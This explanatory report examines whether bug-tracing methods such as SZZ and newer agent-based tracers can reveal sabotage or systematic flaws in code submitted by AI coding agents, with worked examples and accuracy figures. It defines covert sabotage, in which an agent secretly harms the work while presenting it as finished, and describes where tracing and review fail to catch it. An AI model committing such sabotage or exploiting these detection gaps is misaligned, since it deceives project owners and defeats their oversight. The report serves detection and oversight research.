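# Detecting sabotage and flawed changes by AI coding agents in real repositories

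## Commits, fixes and three kinds of harmful change

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, tests and submits code with little human help. Agents now contribute to real software projects, and some of what they submit is flawed. Most of the flaws are presumably mistakes, but an agent could also do damage deliberately, for reasons of its own or because somebody told it to. When somebody fixes a bug, engineers can often use the project's history to find the earlier change that caused it. Researchers have automated that search since 2005, mostly with variants of SZZ, a method named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. Whether the same search could expose harmful changes by agents depends on how projects record their changes and on what counts as harmful.

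### How a change enters a project

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which stores the current version and earlier ones. Many manage it with a program called Git and host it on a website called GitHub. The repository's history is made up of commits, each of which records a set of changes to the files along with an author, a date and a message. Git identifies each commit by a long string of letters and digits, which people usually shorten to the first few characters.

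Contributors to a shared project rarely change its main version directly. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process. The contributor creates a branch (a separate line of work) or a fork (a separate copy of the repository), commits changes there, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project. In code review, other people read the changed lines, comment on them and ask for corrections, to catch problems before they reach the main branch. Once the reviewers are satisfied, somebody merges the changes.

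Alongside human review, automated checks build the program, run its tests and scan the code for known kinds of weakness. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, owners can require some checks to pass before anyone can merge the pull request. A pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because GitHub reports a skipped job as "Success", so a change can satisfy a check that never ran. Tests that do run cover only the situations their writers thought of.

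An agent follows the same process. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a plain-language description of a feature, splits it into steps, writes the code, writes and runs tests, fixes the bugs it finds and prepares a pull request. GitHub adds two precautions for its own agent, Copilot, described in its *Review output from Copilot*. First, where a project requires approvals, the approval of the user who gave Copilot the task does not count, so a second person has to review the changes. Second, the project's automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and keys, do not run on Copilot's changes until a human has inspected the changes and pressed a button. Owners can switch off the second precaution.

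### From a bug back to a commit

Some faults get through all of this. Weeks or years later, a user or developer notices the bug, and somebody writes a fix commit, which repairs it. The earlier commit that caused the bug is the bug-introducing commit. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) defines the search problem as finding, given a fix commit, the set of earlier commits that caused or contributed to the bug. The set often contains one commit, but it contains more when the bug arose from changes spread over several commits.

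The basic tool is git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Git's documentation includes its output for fourteen lines of the Linux kernel's top-level Makefile, a file of build instructions. Beside each line is a shortened commit identifier, an author and a date. The first two lines come from a commit by Cheng Renquan in May 2009, the next five from the repository's first commit, by Linus Torvalds in April 2005, and the last seven from a commit by Michal Marek in July 2014. If one of the last seven lines turned out to be wrong, an investigator would start with Marek's commit.

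`git blame` is only a starting point for tracing a fault, because it shows who last changed a line. A developer who only re-indented a faulty line may therefore get the blame for it. Git can follow a line copied from another file if the user selects that option, but the output doesn't cover lines that were deleted or replaced, according to the Git manual. To trace a line that a fix removed, one has to run the command on the version from just before the fix, which is the central idea of SZZ.

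When nobody knows which line is at fault, git bisect can help find the commit that introduced the bug. The user marks a recent version as bad and an older one as good, and Git checks out the commit halfway between them. The user tests it and reports the result, and the search continues in the half that must contain the change. In Git's example, about twelve commits lay between the two versions, and three tests were enough. The method requires a test that reproduces the bug.

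Some developers record by hand which commit introduced a bug. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* asks anyone who fixes a bug from a specific commit to add a `Fixes:` tag with the first twelve characters of that commit's identifier and its one-line summary. The documentation also asks for a link to the bug report. Tags like these help the kernel's maintainers, and researchers can use them to check how accurately an automatic method identifies the commits that introduced bugs.

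### Scoring a search

Researchers score such methods by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true items that the method finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Risse and Böhme average precision and recall over the fixes before combining them into an F1 score. For example, a tool might be tested on two fix commits. The first fixes a bug that two earlier commits caused. The tool returns four commits, only one of them correct, so its precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1/2. The second fixes a bug that a single commit caused, and the tool returns only that commit, so its precision and recall are both 1. The averages are 0.625 for precision and 0.75 for recall, which give an F1 of about 0.68.

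F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall so that a tool scores low if either is low. Suppose a history of a thousand commits contains one harmful commit, and a tool flags all thousand. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.001. The ordinary average of the two is about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.002.

The scores are calculated from fix commits, so they leave out harmful changes that nobody has repaired. A tool could score perfectly while most of the harm in a project remained. A correct answer also gives no information about why the commit's author wrote the faulty code.

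### Ordinary error, systematic flaw, sabotage

An ordinary error is an unintended one-off mistake in a change. A systematic flaw is an unintended fault that an agent repeats across many changes. Sabotage is a change intended to cause harm while appearing legitimate.

A toy case shows how far these definitions reach. A program keeps a list of ten names, at positions 0 to 9, and an agent submits a function that returns the name at whatever position the caller asks for:

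```
function name_at(position):
    return names[position]
```

The function should reject any position outside the list, but it doesn't. If a caller requests position 12, the program either stops with an error or returns whatever is in memory past the end of the list, depending on the programming language. Programmers call the missing safeguard a bounds check. The eventual fix adds one line above the second line and removes none.

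The check could be missing from the function for three different reasons. It is an ordinary error if the agent wrote dozens of similar functions that month and left the check out of only this one. It is a systematic flaw if the agent picked up a habit in training of omitting the check whenever the position comes from elsewhere in the same program. The same line is then missing from forty projects, though nobody meant any harm. It is sabotage if the agent left the check out to make the program fail and described the function in its pull request as finished.

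The code, the crash and the repair are identical in all three cases. The differences are outside the commit, in the agent's other work and its intent. Counting how often the agent makes the same error can distinguish a one-off slip from a habit, but it can't identify sabotage, which may happen once or forty times.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before coding agents existed. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) sorted flaws by whether they were introduced intentionally or inadvertently, and split the intentional ones into malicious and non-malicious. For example, a programmer who adds a remote debugging feature that also gives intruders a way in has acted intentionally but without malice. They conceded that "Characterizing intention is tricky", but expected the distinction to hold up in practice, since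 nobody writes a Trojan horse (a program that poses as useful while misusing its user's rights) by accident. That seems right for flagrant cases, such as their example of a cash machine that accepts 9999 as the PIN for every card, which is hard to explain as a mistake. The argument is much weaker for a missing bounds check, because their scheme classes omitted checks on things like table size as inadvertent flaws, and a saboteur's deliberate omission would be classed the same way.

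Security practitioners report the same difficulty. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting at which they agreed that intent is very hard to determine from a single commit, and that one might also have to consider the contributor's past and the change's later effects. At a meeting six months earlier, summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), one participant's policy was to assume that any commit could be malicious, and others agreed. This policy avoids the need to determine intent, but it puts every contributor under suspicion.

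The label still matters because each kind of change needs a different response. For an ordinary error, fixing the bug is enough. After a systematic flaw, reviewers also need to search the agent's other work for the same omission. After sabotage, they need to search all of its work for any harmful change. Landwehr and colleagues made a related point about prevention, arguing that more code review and testing should work reasonably well against accidental flaws but is much less likely to help if most of the serious flaws are malicious.

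AI researchers define sabotage in slightly different ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reserves "covert sabotage" for a model that secretly changes the work while presenting it as legitimate, and separately classifies a model that interferes without permission but tells its team. It also distinguishes ordinary mistakes from cases where the model understood that it was going against its operator and went ahead anyway. Such a model may believe that it is preventing harm, so "harm" in the definition of sabotage has to mean harm as judged by the people responsible for the project. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 uses "sabotage risk" more narrowly, for a model's autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and leaves aside cases that depend on deliberate harm by humans. A list of ten names would not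 qualify under that usage, but it does under the broader definition, which also covers a person who directs an agent to do the damage.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using bug tracing to reveal harmful changes by agents rests on five premises:

1. Somebody eventually fixes the harmful change, and the fix is recognisable as one.
2. The fix leads back to the commit that caused the harm.
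3. Investigators can attribute that commit to an agent.
4. The traced commits show a pattern that ordinary error does not explain.
5. The answer comes soon enough and cheaply enough to matter.

The argument needs all of the premises, and the losses compound. If, for illustration, each of premises 1 to 3 held for 80 percent of the harmful changes that satisfied the previous premises, about 51 of every 100 harmful changes would be left to search for a pattern.

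SZZ can fail on the toy function at every step. Nobody will fix the bug until somebody asks for a position past the end of the list or reads the code carefully. If a developer then adds the check while rewriting the whole file, under the message "tidy up", a person or program searching the history for bug fixes will not recognize it as one. Premise 2 is also a problem because the fix itself only adds a line, so git blame has no removed line to trace. Risse and Böhme use a very similar example, a function that doesn't validate its inputs, to explain where SZZ's basic assumption fails.

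Attribution, in premise 3, means deciding which person or agent wrote a commit. This is easy when the agent leaves a mark, and many do. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified agents' pull requests by branch names beginning with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", by the agent Devin's account, and by a line crediting Claude as co-author. They classified pull requests with no such mark and no bot account as human. That rule is reasonable for a large study, but it counts an agent's code as human-written when a developer pastes it into their own commit.

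Premise 4 is a weaker claim than it may seem. If one agent omitted forty bounds checks, one-off slips would not explain the pattern, but a systematic flaw would. So even if all five premises held, they would show only that something other than chance was at work, and the question of intent would remain open. Finding the pattern would still be useful, but a single act of sabotage produces no pattern to find.

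Code review happens before the merge, so unlike tracing, it can keep a harmful change out of the project. Tracing cannot begin until a fix exists, and by then the faulty code may have been running on users' machines for years. Although the change that prompted the search has already been repaired, tracing it can still give reviewers a reason to check the same agent's other, unfixed commits. That check requires someone with enough time to read them.

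## How the SZZ algorithm traces a fix to the commit that caused it

Premise 2, that a fix can be traced to the commit that caused the harm, rests largely on the SZZ algorithm. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller developed it for *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005), which studied what kinds of change later need repair. They needed a way to trace repairs to the changes behind them without reading thousands of commits by hand. Most later methods keep the core of the algorithm and try to correct one of its weaknesses.

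### The procedure

SZZ needs a project's version history and its bug tracker, a database of the bugs that users and developers have reported. It has four steps:

1. Find the fix commits, by searching commit messages for bug numbers and words such as "fixed", and checking the numbers against the tracker.
2. For each fix, list the lines that it deleted or changed.
3. Run `git blame` on the version just before the fix, to find the commit that last touched each of those lines. These commits are the candidates.
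4. Discard any candidate dated after the bug report, since it can't have caused a failure that somebody had already seen. Return the rest.

Step 1 takes some care because a number in a commit message may have nothing to do with a bug. Śliwerski and colleagues gave each possible link two scores. The wording of the message could earn up to two points. Agreement with the bug report could earn up to four, one for each of these conditions: somebody had marked the bug as fixed, the message repeated the report's title, the committer was the developer assigned to the bug, and the report had one of the changed files attached. They accepted a link with at least two points for agreement, or with one if the wording had also scored. This test correctly rejects "Updated copyrights to 2004", where 2004 is a year. It also rejects a real fix whose author typed bug 53784 instead of 53284, because the report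 under the wrong number doesn't match the change.

Step 4 rules out changes made after the bug was reported. For example, if a fix touches three lines that date from 12 February, 23 May and 10 June 2003, and a user reported the bug on 3 April, only the February change can be responsible. However, a later change remains a candidate if it is itself a fix, since it may be a failed first attempt at the same repair, or if it is an acceptable candidate for some other bug.

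*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) skipped steps 1 and 4 when testing SZZ on the Linux kernel, because the kernel's `Fixes:` tags already identify the fixes and there is no accompanying bug tracker.

### A case in which SZZ works

A cinema's program contains a function that returns the price of a ticket. Customers under 5 get in free, and those aged 65 or over should pay 8. The history has five commits:

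| Commit | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 March | Creates the function, which charges everyone 12 |
| C2 | 8 March | Adds the prices for young children and older customers |
| C3 | 15 March | Raises the full price from 12 to 14 |
| C4 | 22 March | Corrects a spelling mistake on the help page, in another file |
| C5 | 29 March | "Fixed bug 31: reduced price starts at 65" |

On 25 March a customer who had just turned 65 complained of paying 14, and a developer recorded the complaint as bug 31. Just before the fix, the function looked like this, with the output of `git blame` on the left:

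```
C1   function price(age):
C2       if age < 5:
C2           return 0
C2       if age > 65:
C2           return 8
C3       return 14
```

C5 changes `age > 65` to `age >= 65`. SZZ identifies C5 as a fix from its message and the matching bug report. The only line C5 changed came from C2, which predates the bug report, so SZZ correctly returns C2.

### Five ways to get it wrong

Suppose the developer who writes C5 leaves the faulty line alone and inserts two lines above it:

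```
    if age == 65:
        return 8
```

This fix is clumsy, but it works, and C2 is still the cause of the bug. As with the missing bounds check, however, the fix deletes nothing, so SZZ returns no commit. Lyu and colleagues show a similar kernel fix, which adds a check and a return statement and removes nothing. They call it a ghost commit, a term from earlier research for a fix or a bug-introducing commit that line tracing cannot link. Another of their kernel examples is a ghost commit that introduced a bug. It only deleted a function call and a blank line, so no line in the file can be traced back to it.

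Later refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, can also hide the commit that caused the bug. If C4 had renamed `age` to `customer_age` throughout the function, it would have been the last commit to touch the faulty line, and SZZ would have returned it. If the renaming had happened on 27 March, after the complaint, the date filter would have removed C4 and left no candidates, which is another way to produce a ghost.

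*Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2006) shows that moving a bracket can mislead SZZ. In its example, one developer writes a test with `==` where it should have `!=`, and a second developer later moves the bracket at the end of that line down to the next. SZZ names the second developer's revision, although the first introduced the bug. Reverts, which undo earlier commits, also mislead SZZ. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of SZZ Variants Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) found reverts among the cases that every variant they tested got wrong.

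Developers also put unrelated edits into a fix. If C5 had raised the full price from 14 to 15 as well as correcting the age limit, SZZ would have traced both lines and returned C2 and C3, although there was nothing wrong with C3. Kim and colleagues describe a fix in Eclipse, a program for writing software, that added a missing condition and happened to delete a blank line. SZZ therefore searched for the commit that had added the blank line.

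Sometimes the cause of a bug is in a different file from the fix. Suppose C2 had correctly written `age >= 65`, and C4 had changed the customer records, in a separate file, to give ages in months instead of years. Six-year-olds would now get the pensioners' price. The developer repairs the function in C5 by multiplying both age limits by twelve. SZZ returns C2, whose lines were correct when written. C4 is not a candidate because it changed only the other file. Lyu and colleagues describe nearly the same problem in the kernel. A commit changed a constant shared by several files, so each file needed a unit conversion, but the commit missed one. The fix had no file in common with the commit that caused the bug.

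Finally, there may be no commit that caused the bug. If the ages came from another company's booking service, and that company switched to months, the function would break in the same way and need the same repair, so SZZ would again return C2. In *How Bugs Are Born*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues call such bugs extrinsic, and call a bug intrinsic if a change to the project's own code introduced it. They studied 116 bugs by hand in Nova, part of the cloud platform OpenStack, and ElasticSearch, a search engine. In one case, ElasticSearch could no longer download plugins from GitHub because GitHub had changed its interface about seven months after a developer wrote the download code. In another, Nova failed on Windows Server 2012, which had a new feature for virtual machines that Nova did not yet handle.

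To tell the two kinds of bug apart, Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues imagine a perfect test for the bug and ask when it would first have failed. For an intrinsic bug, that is at a particular commit, but for the plugin bug it is the day GitHub changed its interface. The next commit to ElasticSearch was only the first one made after that change. Running old versions today, as `git bisect` does, wouldn't reveal this, because every version back to the one that introduced the download code would now fail.

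When SZZ is used to check a coding agent's work, finding no commit is less harmful than finding the wrong one. In the added-lines case, SZZ doesn't trace the bug to any commit. In the last two cases, if an agent wrote C2, SZZ would attribute a bug to that agent that it did not cause. A count of traced bugs per agent would contain both kinds of error.

### Filtering and choosing candidates

The early variants of SZZ keep its central assumption that the lines a fix removes are the lines that were wrong, but they try to discard irrelevant lines.

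AG-SZZ, from Kim and colleagues, ignores comments, blank lines and formatting changes. It also skips fixes that touch unusually many files. The "AG" stands for annotation graph, in which every line of every version is a node and an edge joins each line to the line it came from. By following the edges backwards, the program can find where a line was in an older version, and so which function it belonged to, even if the function has since been renamed. AG-SZZ would solve the problem of the moved bracket but not that of the renamed variable, because a new name is a real change to the code's text.

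MA-SZZ extends the graph to skip "meta-changes", which Rosa and colleagues describe as commits that copy code from one branch to another, merge branches, or change a file's properties, such as who may run it. The assumption is that a commit that changes no source code can't introduce a bug. This is usually true, but removing permission to run a script would break a program without changing its code.

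RA-SZZ can handle the renamed variable. It uses a separate program to detect refactoring and excludes those edits from the trace, so it would skip C4 and reach C2. This depends on the detector being right and on the refactoring having left the program's behaviour unchanged, which the developer intended but may not have achieved. The detectors RA-SZZ relies on work only for Java, so it can't be used on a project like the Linux kernel, which is written in C.

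L-SZZ and R-SZZ each keep only one of the candidates from AG-SZZ. L-SZZ keeps the largest commit and R-SZZ the most recent. In the case where C5 also raised the price, the candidates are C2, which added four lines, and C3, which changed one. L-SZZ would correctly choose C2, while R-SZZ would wrongly choose C3. With a different commit history, R-SZZ could be right and L-SZZ wrong. Both rules are guesses based on where bugs usually come from, not on the bug itself, and neither can give a full answer when two commits caused the bug together.

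V-SZZ takes nearly the opposite approach to R-SZZ. It traces each line back through its predecessors to the earliest commit that touched it. Bao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *V-SZZ*, designed it to work out which released versions of a program are affected by a security vulnerability. According to Risse and Böhme, the reasoning is that vulnerabilities often date from early versions of the code. Because it keeps tracing past each change, V-SZZ would get past the renamed variable without having to detect refactoring. It goes back too far, though, whenever a line was correct at first and a later edit broke it.

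TC-SZZ, by Lyu and colleagues, traces each line back to the commit that first added it and returns every commit in that history. This finds more of the true causes but also flags many more commits that did not cause the bug.

None of this helps when a fix only adds lines. For these fixes, a variant called A-SZZ finds the block of code around the addition and traces all the other lines in the block, as if the fix had changed them. For the two lines inserted into the cinema's function, A-SZZ would add at least C2 to the candidates, and also C1 and C3 if the block is the whole function. Rosa and colleagues instead look at where the program sets and uses the variables in the added lines, and trace only the lines that the addition directly affects. They also filter reverts out of the candidates.

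### Reading the fix

All of these variants work on lines and dates. Apart from the bug number, they don't use the developer's explanation of what was wrong. For C5, that explanation was "reduced price starts at 65", from which any reader could tell which of the two edited lines mattered.

According to *LLM4SZZ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Neural-SZZ uses a language model for code to turn each changed line into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a second neural network to account for how the changed lines relate to one another. A ranking model then orders the deleted lines by how likely each is to be the root of the bug, and the program traces only the top few. This helps when a fix includes unrelated edits, but Neural-SZZ still needs a deleted line to start from and covers only Java.

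LLM4SZZ uses a general-purpose large language model, which reads the fix's commit message and changes, describes the root cause, and picks out the relevant files. Tang and colleagues run this step three times, with the files in a different order each time, because language models tend to overlook the middle of a long text. They keep any file that the model picks at least once.

LLM4SZZ next tests whether the model understands the bug. The model receives the full text of the functions that the fix changed and writes a hint naming the statements that cause the bug and those that repair it. The hint may name lines that the fix left unchanged, which is how LLM4SZZ can handle fixes that only add lines. The model then receives the versions from before and after the fix, one at a time, and must classify each as containing the bug or not.

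If the model gets both right, LLM4SZZ traces the statements named in the hint and goes through the candidate commits from newest to oldest. For each candidate, the model judges whether the bug is present in the code just before and just after the commit. LLM4SZZ returns the first candidate for which the bug is absent before and present after. If the model fails the test, or no candidate fits, LLM4SZZ falls back on a cruder method. The model ranks the suspicious statements in the fix, and the program traces the top ones and returns the most recent commit it finds.

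Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel bug in which a loop read a list without a lock to stop other parts of the system from changing it. Tracing the statements in the hint gave two candidate commits. The newer one had only changed a detail of a message that the loop prints, and the model found the bug in the code both before and after that change. The older one had created the file, so no earlier code could have contained the bug, and LLM4SZZ correctly returned that commit.

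The test seems a sensible precaution, but it is easier than the task that follows. The hint already includes the lines that differ between the two versions, whereas a candidate from years earlier may look quite unlike either of them. However capable the model is, LLM4SZZ gets its candidates from `git blame`, so it can't find the right commit if that commit never touched the lines the model selects.

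### Searching the history

Four tracers from 2026 remove that limit, to different degrees, by letting an agent search the project's history. The commits this agent investigates may come from humans or from other agents.

SZZ-Agent, from Risse and Böhme, begins with ordinary SZZ. In its first stage, the agent reads the fix and each candidate that SZZ found, and selects the earliest one responsible for the bug, or none. If it selects none, or SZZ found no candidates, the second stage collects every earlier commit to the files that the fix touched and runs a binary search over them, much as `git bisect` does, but without running the program. At each midpoint, the agent compares the old code with the versions from just before and just after the fix, and decides whether the bug was already there. Once about thirty commits remain, it reads their changes and picks one. The binary search works only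 if the bug, once introduced, stayed in the code until the fix, and if the agent judges every midpoint correctly, since one mistake discards the half that contains the responsible commit.

While testing SZZ-Agent, Risse and Böhme noticed that it did at least as well without the halving. Simple-SZZ-Agent therefore drops both stages. It gives the agent the fix, all the earlier commits to the affected files (sometimes more than a thousand), and ordinary tools for reading and searching files.

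On 100 kernel fixes, the agent opened about ten files and ran about three text searches per fix, rather than reading everything. The search patterns had a median length of 21 characters. The agent took 48 percent of them from the lines that the fix removed and 44 percent from the fix's message. In one case, the function `fsleep` must not run in a certain context, according to the fix's message, and searching for "fsleep" led to the commit that had added the call. In another, the agent applied the idea behind SZZ by searching for a faulty expression that the fix had removed, `blk->size >> 2`, and found the commit that introduced it.

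A third kernel fix removed no lines and added three to check for a missing value. The agent took a function's name from the fix's message and searched for the commit that had introduced the function. The same approach should work on the missing bounds check in `name_at`, because the name is distinctive and a search for it would find the commit that created the function. This answers the most obvious objection to premise 2, as long as the fix or its message contains something distinctive to search for.

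*AgenticSZZ* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) organises the history into a graph before the agent sees it. The graph's nodes are commits, files and functions. Its edges record the order of commits, the files and functions each commit changed, and the file each function belongs to. To choose the commits, the program starts from those that `git blame` returns and walks back through the history of the same files, which is meant to catch bugs older than the last edit. It also walks back from the fix to catch commits that broke previously correct code. For a fix that only adds lines, it starts by tracing the two lines on either side of each addition.

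The agent receives up to 20 candidate commits in order of priority, with those from `git blame` at the top. It can look up details, follow edges to other commits that changed the same function, and read the full changes of up to three commits before it decides. It can also overrule the ranking. Shi and colleagues' method returns one commit per fix, so when two commits caused a bug, it can identify only one of them.

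SZZ-Agent, Simple-SZZ-Agent and AgenticSZZ all take their candidate commits from the history of files that the fix or the blamed commits changed. In the example with ages in months, C4 changed only the customer records, so all three would probably not consider it.

*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent search more widely by giving it five tools based on Git commands. The agent can show a commit, run `git blame`, find commits that added or removed a given piece of text, follow the history of one function, and search the whole project as it stood at a past date. The researchers used 50 kernel bugs to work out the agent's instructions, which are to start with `git blame`, keep tracing if the result is only a merge or a refactoring, and broaden the search if tracing fails. A separate program shortens the tools' output so that it doesn't overwhelm the agent, and the investigation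 ends after at most 15 rounds.

In one case, an agent traced a bug in the kernel's code for storage devices. The fix changed a driver, and `git blame` led to a commit that had only replaced indirect function calls with direct ones. The agent recognized this as refactoring and searched the project for the function involved, which led it to a shared library. A search for commits mentioning the function found nothing useful, so the agent followed the history of an older function that the refactoring had replaced. That led to a 2017 commit that had rewritten how the library handles events. After checking three more files, the agent correctly named that commit, which was four years older than the fix and in a different file.

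When several commits look responsible, the agent is instructed to ask whether the bug would exist without each of them. This doesn't settle every case. In the months example, the bug depends on both C4 and C2, because without C2 there would be no reduced price to get wrong. Lyu, Shi and colleagues add a rule that a commit counts only if it introduces faulty logic, not if it merely exposes an older fault. Under that rule the answer is C4, provided the agent can tell that C2 was correct when it was written.

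All of these tools still have trouble with bugs that come from outside the project, because they are designed to find a commit that caused the bug. If SZZ-Agent's first stage finds no such commit, a second stage runs and ends with the agent choosing the most likely one. If the booking company switched to months, the cinema's history would contain the lines that stopped working, but the evidence of the switch would be in the booking company's records.

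## How often tracing finds the right commit

To measure a tracer's accuracy, researchers need a record of fixes whose causes are already known. Śliwerski and colleagues had no such record in 2005 and did not measure SZZ's accuracy. Most researchers who proposed later variants checked the results by hand, on 25 to 365 fixes. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues objected that researchers who did not develop a project don't always know it well enough to say which commit caused a bug. Recent evaluations mostly use three other records, two of which rely on the developers' own judgement.

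### Three records of the right answer

Rosa and colleagues looked for fixes whose developers had named the commit at fault in the commit message, as in "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". They started with 19.6 million commits that developers had sent to GitHub between 2011 and 2020. A program searched the messages for a commit identifier alongside words for fixing and for a bug, checked how the words related grammatically, and discarded reverts. That left 3,585 commits. Two researchers then read each message independently, and they excluded any commit that either of them objected to. The final dataset has 1,930 fixes from 1,625 projects.

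These links are probably reliable, but the record averages little more than one fix per project. Lyu and colleagues point out that it has only three fixes from FFmpeg, a video-processing project with a very long history. The record also contains only bugs whose origin a developer worked out and wrote down, which probably leaves out many of the bugs that are hardest to trace.

The Linux kernel offers far more fixes from a single project. Its developers began using `Fixes:` tags in their present form in October 2013, and by November 2022 there were 76,046 usable tagged fixes. Other developers review the tags along with the rest of the commit. A few tags contain typos, but over 99 percent refer to a commit that exists.

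Lyu and colleagues manually checked whether the tags on 383 Linux kernel fixes pointed to the commits that caused the bugs. About four-fifths clearly did. Some of the others pointed to the commit that created a function, although the function became involved in a bug only later. In 26 cases, the researchers did not know the kernel well enough to judge. The results of a tracer that always found the true cause would therefore still not match some of the tags.

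The third record covers Apache Software Foundation projects, which are mostly written in Java. According to Risse and Böhme, Wen and colleagues compiled it by hand in 2019 from 333 bugs in seven projects, and later evaluations use about 240 of them. Wen and colleagues are also researchers, so the earlier objection applies here too. However, this record more often lists several causes for one bug, with an average of 1.46 bug-introducing commits per fix, compared with 1.04 in a large sample of the kernel record.

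### SZZ and its variants

Rosa and colleagues ran nine versions of SZZ on the 1,115 fixes in programming languages that their tools could handle. The version closest to the original found 69 percent of the true bug-introducing commits (recall), but only 39 percent of the commits it returned were correct (precision). R-SZZ, which keeps only the most recent candidate, had 57 percent recall and 66 percent precision. Its F1 of 0.61 was the highest of the nine. On the 129 fixes with a real bug report, discarding candidates dated after the report raised R-SZZ's precision only from 64 to 67 percent.

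SZZ Unleashed, a publicly available program, had the highest recall, 72 percent, but its precision was 9 percent, so it returned about ten wrong commits for every right one. The program needs the date of a bug report, which most of the fixes lack, so Rosa and colleagues helped it by supplying an invented date one minute after the last bug-introducing commit. A few fixes accounted for many of the wrong commits. For three of them, the program returned 72 commits, of which three were correct. Leaving out every fix with more than 20 candidates doubled the precision to 18 percent and lowered the recall to 67 percent. Rosa and colleagues suspected that the program was malfunctioning in isolated cases, which would make this a poor measure of the method itself, but anyone who downloaded the tool and ran it on an agent's commits would have had the same problem.

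On the kernel, the six variants that Lyu and colleagues tested all had an F1 between 0.46 and 0.51. Plain SZZ had a recall of 58 percent and a precision of 42 percent. Because all six variants tended to succeed and fail on the same fixes, running several of them together would add little. Lyu and colleagues also sorted the results of plain SZZ by where the true commit was:

| Result for plain SZZ | Share of 76,046 kernel fixes |
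|---|---|
| Found every bug-introducing commit | 57.7% |
| Found some but not all | 1.3% |
| Failed: the fix only adds lines | 17.5% |
| Failed: the bug-introducing commit only removed lines | 0.5% |
| Failed: the commit is further back in the history of the same lines | 4.1% |
| Failed: it is elsewhere in the history of the same function | 6.6% |
| Failed: it is elsewhere in the history of the same file | 5.2% |
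| Failed: it is not in the history of any file the fix changed | 7.2% |

Ghost commits are the largest cause of failure, and nearly all of them are fixes that only add lines, like the missing bounds check. They make up 17.47 percent of kernel fixes, more than twice the median of 7.64 percent in an earlier study of Apache projects. When Lyu and colleagues removed the ghost commits from the test, SZZ's recall rose from 58 to 71 percent. The other kind of ghost commit, which introduces a bug by only removing lines, matters little because commits that only remove lines make up 5.3 percent of the kernel's history but only 0.7 percent of its bug-introducing commits.

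Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2,272 bug-introducing commits drawn from all three records. Running `git blame` on the lines each fix changed led directly to 57.2 percent of them. Another 28 percent were elsewhere in the project's history, and 14.1 percent belonged to fixes with no removed lines to trace. More than a third of the cases that `git blame` could reach had several candidate commits.

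### Letting an agent search

Risse and Böhme tested their two agents on samples from all three records. Their budget limited them to 200 kernel fixes, 100 GitHub fixes in C or C++, 75 GitHub fixes in Java, and 243 Apache fixes. Because the message of a fix often identifies the correct commit, they deleted the `Fixes:` lines and replaced the identifiers of the correct commits with a placeholder. The agents had no internet access and worked in a folder of extracted files and changes instead of the Git repository, so they could not look up the removed identifiers.

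A language model might still have seen the tags in training. The main model in these tests, Claude Opus 4.5, has a training cutoff of August 2025. Risse and Böhme therefore collected 5,275 more pairs of kernel fixes and bug-introducing commits, with fixes dated between September 2025 and January 2026, and tested the tracers on a random sample of 100 fixes. The F1 scores were:

| Method | Kernel | GitHub, C/C++ | GitHub, Java | Apache | Newer kernel fixes |
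|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZZ (2005) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| LLM4SZZ (2025) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| SZZ-Agent (2026) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent (2026) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

On the main kernel sample, the best score rose by 10 points over twenty years of work, and Simple-SZZ-Agent raised it by another 17. Six variants from those years, including AG-SZZ and V-SZZ, scored between 0.44 and 0.52, all below the original SZZ algorithm.

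The agents did at least as well on the newer kernel fixes as on the older ones, so memorised tags can't explain their success. The training data may have included the bug-introducing commits, since many are older than the cutoff, but it did not identify them as faulty. As Risse and Böhme acknowledge, this leaves open how well the agents would do on a project whose history the model has never seen. A company's private code would be such a project.

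A better language model doesn't explain the gain either. When Risse and Böhme replaced LLM4SZZ's usual model with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, the tool's score on the kernel rose only from 0.64 to 0.65. LLM4SZZ relies on `git blame` for candidate commits, which limits how much a better model can help.

The choice of model matters once the model can search. On the newer kernel fixes, Simple-SZZ-Agent scored 0.74 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.82 with Opus 4.5, both running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The highest score, 0.86, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. The OpenHands agents processed three to four times as much text, which may be why they did better. Its 0.04 lead over Opus 4.5 amounts to about four fixes in a sample of 100, so it isn't clear that this combination is really the best.

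### What the agents rely on and where they fail

To find out which information matters, Risse and Böhme withheld parts of the newer kernel fixes from SZZ-Agent. The agent scored 0.81 with both the fix's message and its changed lines, 0.77 with only the message, and 0.73 with only the changed lines. With neither, it scored 0.48, worse than plain SZZ.

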